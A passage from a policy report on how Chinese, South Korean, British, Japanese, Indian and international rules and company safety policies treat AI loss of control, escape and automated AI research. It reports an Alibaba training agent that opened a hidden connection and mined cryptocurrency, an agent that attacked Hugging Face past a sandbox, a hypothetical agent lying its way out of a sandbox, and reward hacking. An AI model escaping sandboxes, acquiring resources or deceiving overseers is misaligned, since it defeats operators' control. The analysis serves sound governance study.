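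The rules on ethics review, which ten government departments issued on a trial basis in spring 2026, reach further inside companies. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review that work, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), and certain high-risk activities also need an expert review. According to the University of Turku, these activities include systems that make autonomous decisions in safety-critical areas, and government departments organise the expert reviews.

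This rule comes closer than any other binding Chinese rule to regulating autonomy itself. The duty depends on the risk of the activity, not on a public launch, so it could apply to an unreleased research agent. But a company could argue that writing training code, unlike running a power grid, is not a safety-critical area. If that argument were right, only the company's own ethics committee would have to review the agent.

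| Rule | What it covers | Could it apply to a model that acts on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Services offered to the public | Only marginally, since the duties concern content |
| Human-like AI measures (2026) | Services that offer emotional interaction to the public | No |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2026) | Networks and the people who operate or attack them | Yes, mainly after an intrusion |
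| Ethics review rules (2026) | AI work that may pose ethical risks | Yes, especially in safety-critical areas |

### What the national safety framework recommends

TC260 deals with loss of control much more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it updated to version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The framework describes nearly 30 risks and matches them with technical countermeasures. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) stress that the framework is not binding, but that many of the country's leading AI experts worked on it, along with companies including Alibaba and Huawei.

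China's framework warns that sudden leaps in AI's intelligence could lead to systems "autonomously acquiring external resources, self-replicating, developing self-awareness and seeking external power" (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). These systems could then compete with humanity for control.

This goes well beyond the EU's definition of loss of control and is harder to apply. A laboratory can test whether a model copies itself to another server, but there is no accepted test for self-awareness. A regulator who waited for signs of self-awareness could also miss an agent that does great damage without showing any.

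The passage comes close to describing recursive self-improvement. TC260 warns of a leap in intelligence, which could come from a model that trains its successor or from human researchers with a better method. The passage gives companies little guidance on how much of their research they can safely hand to a model.

As a countermeasure, TC260 recommends a system of human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, it also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control". Presumably, a circuit breaker would stop a system automatically after a specific event, such as a burst of connections to unknown servers, while one-click control would let a person stop it with a single command.

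Both measures work only on computers that the operator controls. This is a particular problem in China, where developers release many of their best models for anyone to download. TC260 discusses risks from open models, including defects that spread to every product built on them. Sheehan and Singer find its answer unsatisfying because it only calls for better assessment of how security flaws spread.

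### What changed from version 1.0

China's first AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2024, already warned about loss of control, though some accounts make version 2.0 sound like the first official warning. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control among the risks in version 1.0. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* also credited that version with "substantial treatment" of frontier risks.

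TC260 mostly added a more detailed response. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory quoted by Jiang, points to a new governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first. Geopolitechs compares the first version to a declaration and the second, which has more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life, to an instruction manual. For the development stage, for example, TC260 recommends having a way to return to an earlier version of a model. That could help if a new version behaved badly and the developer noticed in time.

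Sources disagree about whether version 2.0 of the framework added a third category of risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes "derivative" risks, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies, as a new category beside risks inherent in the technology and risks from its use. Jiang also reports that the category is new, but Geopolitechs attributes all three categories to version 1.0 as well. The disagreement hardly affects loss of control, which TC260 covered in both versions.

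The new grading system could matter much more. TC260 proposes five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where an organisation uses a system, how intelligent the system is and how widely the organisation uses it. A coding agent's intelligence could therefore raise its grade even if its job was ordinary, which isn't the case under the EU's tiers. But an agent used by 20 engineers might still get a low grade for scale, even if those engineers were building the company's next model.

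TC260 published version 3.0 in September 2026, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported. The wording discussed above is from version 2.0.

### From advice to standards

China can turn non-binding guidance into rules quickly. Four months after publishing version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry out that version. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the time version 2.0 was published. Ten days after that, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on risk grading. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulations much faster than the United States does with comparable guidance.

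The labelling example shows the limits of this argument. The government already wanted to control synthetic content, and a label is easy to specify and check. Nobody knows how to write an equally simple standard for whether a model would resist shutdown. Standards on loss of control may therefore take longer, even if officials want them just as much.

TC260 has started on the technical groundwork, publishing a 90-page report on AI agent safety in 2026. The report, described in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, divides an agent's abilities into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 security threats with measures against each. Most of the threats are immediate, such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use, and failures that spread between components. But the measures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to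 intervene, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

A ban on unauthorised tool use would address the escape case better than a warning about self-awareness. A company could limit which servers an agent can contact without finding out whether the agent tends to seek power, but it would have to check that the limits worked better than OpenAI's sandbox did in the Hugging Face case.

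China has also begun to plan for AI emergencies. Its national emergency response plan, revised in 2025, mentions AI risks, and a standards body has published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. According to Concordia AI, the guidelines create procedures and institutional foundations but mention frontier risks only briefly. They would help a provider decide whom to call when its chatbot produces illegal content much more than they would help it respond to an agent that had copied itself to servers in several countries.

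### What developers have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about their safety work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists the commitments among the main safety developments of early 2025. Like the White House Accord, the commitments carry no penalties. They also don't include a promise like the EU Code's not to proceed with a model when its risks are unacceptable.

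The most detailed Chinese plan for such a decision comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI. Their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) uses two thresholds for each risk. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a danger the developer should not accept. The developer can release a model that is below the yellow line and keep monitoring it. If the model is between the two lines, the developer should add safeguards and restrict the release. If it is above the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

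The Shanghai framework's lines resemble the risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice, except that they are the same for every developer. Chinese developers don't have to follow the framework.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested leading models against the lines in July 2025. It examined seven risks, including "uncontrolled" AI research and, separately, self-replication. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for AI research. For self-replication and strategic deception, most models stayed in the green zone, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, reached the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion.

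Those results were fairly reassuring at the time, but they are now well over a year old, and the models of late 2026 are far better at programming and research. Models reached the warning level for copying themselves before they reached it for doing research unsupervised, and that order may still hold. If it does, a country that waits for automated AI research before regulating loss of control will act too late.

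Concordia AI's newer evaluations are less reassuring. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold, according to the titles collected in Concordia AI. A higher risk index does not mean that anyone has lost control of a model, but the May finding matters for regulation because it suggests that progress against misuse does not carry over to loss of control.

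Developers have also made changes. ByteDance has a new safety department, the developer of Kimi has curbed its model's use for cyberattacks, and the developer of GLM-5.3 released that model in stages. DeepSeek has worked on reducing reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by cheating on its task. DeepSeek's work is the most relevant of these changes to loss of control, because agents less prone to cheating might have been less likely to attack Hugging Face.

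### An escape at Alibaba

At least one Chinese developer has described an agent that got around its restrictions. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an Alibaba agent called ROME, describes an incident during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers first suspected an ordinary security breach, then traced the traffic to their own agent. Without being asked to, it had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

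The incident was small and mainly harmed the company itself. But the agent acquired resources and acted outside human instructions, both of which TC260 had warned about. It did so without any sign of self-awareness, which supports the case for rules based on behaviour.

The incident would also have been difficult to regulate. ROME was still in training and not available to the public, so the 2023 measures did not apply to it. It did not break into a hospital or bring down a network, so it probably didn't cause the kind of damage that requires a report within four hours. The developers treated the incident as an internal security problem, fixed it and published what they had learned. Publishing was good scientific practice, but another company could have kept the incident secret.

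### Is the official concern real?

Evidence that China's leaders care about loss of control grew stronger in 2026. In July, Xi attended the country's main AI conference for the first time and spoke about the risk of losing control of AI. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, this was his first known mention of a loss-of-control risk specific to AI, although he had given a similar warning about future technologies in general at a Politburo meeting in January. In September, China's AI regulator also flagged loss of control, Concordia AI reported.

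Concern about self-improvement has also reached senior officials, at least indirectly. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at a conference three months later that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. This does not prove that he told the Politburo the same thing.

It is less clear what officials mean by the term. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. The ordinary Chinese word can mean either that something no longer works according to its rules or that people can no longer manage it. A misbehaving chatbot could fit the first meaning, but only something much more serious would clearly fit the second. DigiChina doubts whether Xi was referring to misalignment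 as AI safety researchers understand it. His distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" could reflect worry about unpredictable models, but such a brief phrase is weak evidence of that.

Sceptics can also point to the government's actions. Sheehan and Singer write that control over political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that Beijing puts development ahead of risk in both words and actions. Recent enforcement fits this description. The University of Turku reports campaigns against AI misuse and deepfakes, action against services that had not filed with regulators, and cases against people who set up counterfeit DeepSeek websites. None of these examples involves a model acting against its developer's wishes.

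Not all experts close to the state treat loss of control as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. That ranking came before the agent incidents of 2026. An expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* may have described the government's position most fairly, saying that safety has risen much higher on its agenda but officials "haven't made up their mind".

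The two readings are compatible. Sheehan and Singer note that if AI escaped human control, it would also escape the Communist Party's control, so a government preoccupied with control has reason to fear this. Some of the tools it built for censorship could also help guard against loss of control. Chinese officials already vet chatbots before launch and could ask for a test of whether an agent stays inside its sandbox, while a US state would first have to pass a law to require one.

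If concern about loss of control had changed China's policy, binding rules would reflect it, and so far they mostly don't. A general AI law could write that concern into binding rules, but in 2025 Concordia AI saw no rush to pass one, and the draft laws it was reporting on in October 2026 came from experts, not the legislature. The standard on risk grading may show sooner whether this is changing. If it gives highly capable agents a high grade even when only a company's own staff use them, and regulators attach duties to that grade, the warnings in TC260's frameworks will have begun to have legal effect.

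### The three cases in China

In the misuse case, criminals who use a public chatbot to attack a hospital break the law, and the 2023 measures require the provider to act against users who do illegal things with its service. This may include restricting or suspending their accounts and reporting them. The model itself might not refuse to help, though. The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. If the criminals downloaded an open model and ran it themselves, the provider would have no account to suspend.

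In the escape case, the company whose servers the agent entered must respond to the intrusion and, if the damage is serious enough, report it within hours. The developer's position is less certain. The ban on breaking into networks fits a hacker better than a company whose agent did something nobody wanted. If the agent was part of a public service, the CAC has plenty of leverage over the provider, including through its filing. If the agent escaped during a test before release, the 2023 measures don't apply, and a circuit breaker is recommended but not required.

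In the self-improvement case, the 2023 measures don't apply to the old model while the company keeps it private. The ethics review rules are the only binding rules likely to apply before something goes wrong, and they may require only approval by the company's own committee. If the company offered the successor to the public, the model would have to go through a security assessment and filing, mostly to check its content. Even without a specific rule to rely on, Chinese officials can summon a company's executives and tell them to change course, so the government might be able to stop the project if it knew about it. But none of these rules requires the company to report that a model is building its successor.

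## What do other countries and international agreements require?

South Korea has a general AI law that places safety duties on developers of the largest models. The United Kingdom, Japan and India rely on voluntary testing and guidelines. The main international agreements either place duties on governments or have no legal force.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. By then, the EU's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and California's law had been in force for three weeks. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that Korean officials nonetheless described the Act's safety duties for frontier AI as a world first.

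Part of the Act resembles the EU's high-risk tier. It covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as energy, drinking water, nuclear safety, hiring and lending, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Companies must assign people to oversee these systems. The list does not include agents that write training code, so the part most relevant to loss of control is Article 32, which covers AI trained with very large amounts of computation.

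Under Article 32, companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of such a system. They must also monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT). A government decree sets the training compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's. Digital Today reports that the duty applies only if the AI also uses state-of-the-art technology and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or fundamental rights.

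The third condition is circular because a company has to assess the risks of its AI only if the AI already poses a serious risk. A company that has done little testing could therefore claim to be exempt. The EU avoids this problem by presuming that a model above its compute threshold has systemic risk unless the provider proves otherwise.

Neither Article 32 nor the definition of risk in MSIT's draft notice on implementing it mentions loss of control. The definition, quoted in BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), measures risk by how likely an AI is to harm someone's life, body or fundamental rights, and how serious that harm could be. Under the draft, a safety incident occurs when a risk becomes reality, or public safety suffers serious harm, "due to a malfunction of an AI or a similar cause". Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control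 as a malfunction, so this wording fits an AI agent that escapes human control better than a model that follows a criminal's instructions.

The draft would require a company to report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it, well before the normal deadlines in the US state laws. The company would have to file a second report within seven days of the first, and a final report within 15 days covering the cause, the scale of the harm and how it will prevent a repeat.

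BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objects that the draft's definitions are too broad. Korea's constitution counts privacy and property among fundamental rights, so a minor error could in theory be reportable. BSA wants to limit reports to specific harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage. That would reduce trivial reports, but it would also remove the draft's main advantage for loss of control, that an agent's break-in could be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

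BSA also wants the reporting deadline to start only once a company has confirmed that a reportable incident occurred. This would give companies a reason to investigate slowly, so New York's "reasonably believe" rule seems better.

Another of BSA's objections is more convincing. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a customer adds 2 × 10^25 in further training. The total exceeds the threshold, and if the further training counts as a "substantial modification", the customer takes on all the duties in Article 32. The customer may have no way of knowing whether the original training gave the model a tendency to evade oversight. The original developer would know more but have no duties under the article, because its model was below the threshold.

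BSA asked MSIT to defer the notice while a working group reviews the Act. MSIT published guidelines on Article 32 in January 2026, but Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* describes them as a reference instrument, not as rules themselves.

### Small fines and a power to order changes

According to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, companies can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, or ignoring an order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that broke Article 32, for example by skipping its risk assessment, would therefore be fined only if it also ignored such an order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), one-fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation.

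MSIT promised a grace period of at least a year for these fines, so they should not begin before late January 2027. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* adds that the grace period also covers investigations, with exceptions for serious harm.

South Korea's power to order a developer to stop matters more than its fines. The three US state laws don't include this power. A $20,000 fine would have little effect on a company with billions in revenue, but the company could lose customers and goodwill in South Korea if it openly defied a government order.

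South Korea's government also worries about people gradually depending too much on AI. Its AI ethics principles of August 2026 mention excessive reliance and the weakening of human autonomy, which is close to what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. The principles set out shared values and do not create enforceable duties.

### The United Kingdom tests by agreement

The United Kingdom has no law specifically on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to act autonomously and escape human control. The Institute's RepliBench tests (2025) divide self-replication into steps such as obtaining computing power, copying a model's weights and staying active on a new server.

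Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily. It can advise them, publish findings and warn ministers, but it cannot demand access to a model, inspect one that a company keeps to itself, delay a release or order a company to fix a problem. Companies have good reasons to cooperate because few others can match the institute's expert testing. But a company can still refuse access to its most worrying model, even though an independent test would be most useful there.

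In its 2024 election manifesto, the UK's governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government's AI update, published a week earlier, listed no frontier AI bill. A comprehensive bill might not address loss of control. If it focused mainly on human rights, legislators would still have to decide whether to require testing of unreleased models and reporting of escapes.

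### Japan and India

Japan's AI law of 2025 mainly promotes research and use. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy but does not penalise those that refuse. *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), from the communications and economy ministries (MIC and METI), gives businesses more detailed, voluntary guidance. Its section on advanced AI systems draws on the Hiroshima Process, a 2023 G7 initiative whose code of conduct asks developers to look for risks from models that copy themselves or train other models. Japan has therefore endorsed international guidance on both dangers but has not made it binding on companies.

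India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control as a category of risk, alongside others such as malicious use and discrimination. The guidelines are voluntary and describe a separate AI law as unnecessary at that stage. India's existing laws on cybercrime and data protection apply, but they do not require developers to test whether their models might escape control.

### The Council of Europe convention

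In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The treaty covers the design, development, use and decommissioning of AI systems (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024). It aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not explicitly mention loss of control.

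The convention places duties on states, not directly on companies. A government that joins must apply it to public authorities. For private companies, the government can either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option when it signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Two countries could therefore both comply while placing very different demands on an AI developer.

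Article 3 exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception suits the escape case better than the AI Act's testing exemption, because it depends on what the test could do to other people. If an agent under test could reach a hospital's patient records, the test could interfere with the patients' right to privacy. The government would then have to address the risk, though the treaty lets it choose how.

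The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in September 2024, Irish Tech News reported. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Canada, Japan, Iceland and Israel are among the countries that have signed but not ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

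The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so it counts towards the five but not the three. The United States looks unlikely to ratify while Trump opposes what he calls "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

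### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and the list later grew to 20. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

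Like its counterpart in the EU's Code, this promise covers development as well as release, and it applies to models that never leave the company. But each company again sets its own thresholds, and nobody can penalise it for breaking the promise.

The companies have only partly kept their commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks later that year. It is less clear whether they would stop development. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, because a careful company that stops alone may be overtaken by a less careful one. But the Seoul promise has no exception for competition,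 so the new policy is hard to reconcile with it.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Trump and Xi met in Washington days later and agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

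The White House called the dialogue between the U.S. and China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's statement instead called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported.

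In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Sputnik also reported that the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly about serious AI incidents.

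Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). These standards differ, because an AI system that chose and attacked a single vehicle on its own would violate the first but perhaps not the second.

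The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a broader account, reporting that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the military agreement. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained by late November how the agreement would work.

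It is unclear whether the exchange promised by November took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither VOA nor The Straits Times describes a separate session of the dialogue. The exchange happened only if the leaders' conversation counts or if officials met without announcing it.

The incident channel between the US and China could be useful if an agent copied itself to servers in both countries, because each government might see only part of the problem. But US developers do not have to report such an escape to any federal agency, so the US government might learn of it from the press and have little to tell China that was not already public.

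### Who has to follow these measures?

| Measure | Who is legally bound | How it treats loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies whose AI meets the conditions of Article 32 | Not named in Article 32, but can fall under its general duty to reduce risk |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Not named |
| UK testing | Nobody | Tested if the developer agrees |
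| Japanese guidelines | Nobody | Linked to international guidance on self-replication |
| Indian guidelines | Nobody | Listed as a risk |
| Seoul commitments | Nobody | Depends on the thresholds each company sets |
| US–China dialogue | Nobody | Human control is a stated aim |

### The three cases in South Korea

South Korea's law is the strongest of these measures, because it places duties directly on developers and lets the government issue orders.

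In the misuse case, a developer covered by Article 32 must assess and reduce the risk that criminals will use its model to attack a hospital. But it may not have to report an attack, because under the draft notice an incident must result from a malfunction "or a similar cause", and the model did what its user wanted. If the criminals used a jailbreak, MSIT could argue that a safeguard had malfunctioned.

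In the escape case, the draft would give the developer 24 hours to report the incident if the agent injured a patient. Copying a company's files might also be reportable if it infringed someone's privacy or property rights. But if staff stopped the agent before it affected anyone, no report would be due because no risk would have become reality, even if the agent had lied to get out of its sandbox. California's law could require a report in that case.

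The self-improvement case depends on whether Article 32 covers a model that nobody outside the company can use. The Act defines an AI developer as someone who "develops and provides AI", according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. A company that has never offered AI to anyone would probably fall outside this definition. If the company already sells another model in South Korea, MSIT could argue that the company is an AI developer and that Article 32 covers any sufficiently large system it builds, even one it doesn't provide to anyone.

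The company could reply that it does not "provide" the unreleased model. The Act covers foreign activities only when they affect South Korea's market or users, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, so the company could also cite this limit if the model runs in San Francisco. The draft decree expressly exempted some internal use from the transparency duties, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. MSIT could argue that the safety duties therefore still apply to internal use, while the company could argue that those duties never covered internal use and so needed no exemption.

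If MSIT won, the company would have to assess the risks of letting the model build its successor and send the results to the ministry. Otherwise, the company could start the project without telling the South Korean government.

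## Does any law regulate AI that builds AI, and should one?

No law in force limits how much of its AI research a company may hand over to AI, or requires it to get a government's permission first. Some rules require developers to consider the danger. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of loss of control. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they have assessed from internal use, and New York and Illinois will require the same from January 2027. In China, a company's own ethics committee may have to approve automating AI research.

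No law requires a company to report how much of its research it has automated. The Code comes closest, because a signatory's Model Report must describe how the company uses the model to develop other models. But the Code sets no measure of automation. A statement such as "Our engineers use the model to write code" would be true whether AI did a tenth of the work or nearly all of it. The report is also due only when a model reaches the market.

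Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, reached much the same conclusion in February 2026. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional, he found no requirements to test systems engineered by other AI systems, and "no specific legal constraints" on what developers do with the results.

### How much of AI research is automated?

The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and reported that its staff had used early versions to monitor and debug the model's own training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by September the company had, by its own measurements, built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the intern and choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful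 tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal, which Kwon and Casper quote, is "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of that research in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when it led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure would be too high if those models overrated Claude's contribution. Anthropic also reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but more code does not necessarily mean better models.

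METR could examine the results rather than the amount of work. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed results for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

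The doubling reflects all causes combined. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The employees it interviewed said research advances mainly with AI's help, not through work AI does entirely alone. In informal polls, some staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

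Until this autumn there was a good case that the pace of progress had not doubled for any sustained period. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and then 1.7 times with Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 times by adding newer models that Anthropic had not released. Looking only at released models, one can still argue that the pace has hardly changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos.

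The new figure is also uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks have clear answers, which may make AI look more capable than it is, and METR acknowledges that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison.

Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the details could show rivals how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the evidence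 from competitors but not from a regulator.

If the pace of AI progress doubled and stayed there, the annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028 would cover what used to be two years of progress, and a quarterly summary in California would cover what used to be six months. Regulators would also have to assess capabilities that were changing faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

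### The companies' own thresholds

No law defines how much automation of AI research is too much, so the only definitions in use are those the companies wrote for themselves, several of which Pistillo quotes. OpenAI's policy covers a system's ability "to accelerate AI research, including to increase the system's own capability". Anthropic has one threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one for a model that causes "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Google's policy refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

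The table lists each company's threshold for a major acceleration. OpenAI's comes from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google's from its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | When the threshold is crossed | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI research is fully automated, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
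| Anthropic | AI dramatically accelerates progress | Since February 2026, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor |
| Google | AI use makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Google tightens security and reviews safety before large-scale internal use |

OpenAI's threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. Before 2026, Anthropic's policy defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, in one year. OpenAI's threshold requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic may have reached its own threshold, but a company moving at the same speed would be far below OpenAI's. Google gives no number, so it could argue that this speed does or does not meet its threshold.

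Thezvi quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra as writing that Anthropic's threshold "looks like" it has already been crossed. Anthropic could dispute this because METR compared the present with 2024 and 2025, not with the period in the old definition. In November, McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy.

If Anthropic has crossed the threshold, no law specifies what it must do next, so the company removed the main consequence the threshold might have had when it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones.

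California can enforce a company's published safety framework, but thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law that is separate from its voluntary policy. California therefore probably could not sue over a threshold that appeared only in the voluntary policy, unless the company had misled the public about it.

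### Why compute thresholds wear out

The laws on frontier models use training compute to decide whom to regulate. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so models with that capability gradually fall below a fixed threshold.

Suppose that training a model that can run a research project from start to finish takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP today. That is twice the US states' threshold of 10^26 and 20 times the EU's threshold of 10^25. The table shows how much computation the same capability would take at two assumed rates of efficiency improvement, threefold and sixfold a year.

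| | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| After one year | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 2.2 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| After three years | 7.4 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^23 |

At the threefold rate, the compute needed to train a model with this capability drops below the states' threshold in under eight months and below the EU's in about two years and nine months. At the sixfold rate, those times shorten to less than five months and about 20 months. Once the compute drops below the states' threshold, a developer that trained a model just as good at AI research from scratch would no longer count as a frontier developer in California.

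Automated research could speed this up. If AI doubled the pace of efficiency gains, two years of threefold improvement would take one year, making the yearly gain ninefold. The compute needed to reach the capability would then fall below the EU's threshold in about 16 months.

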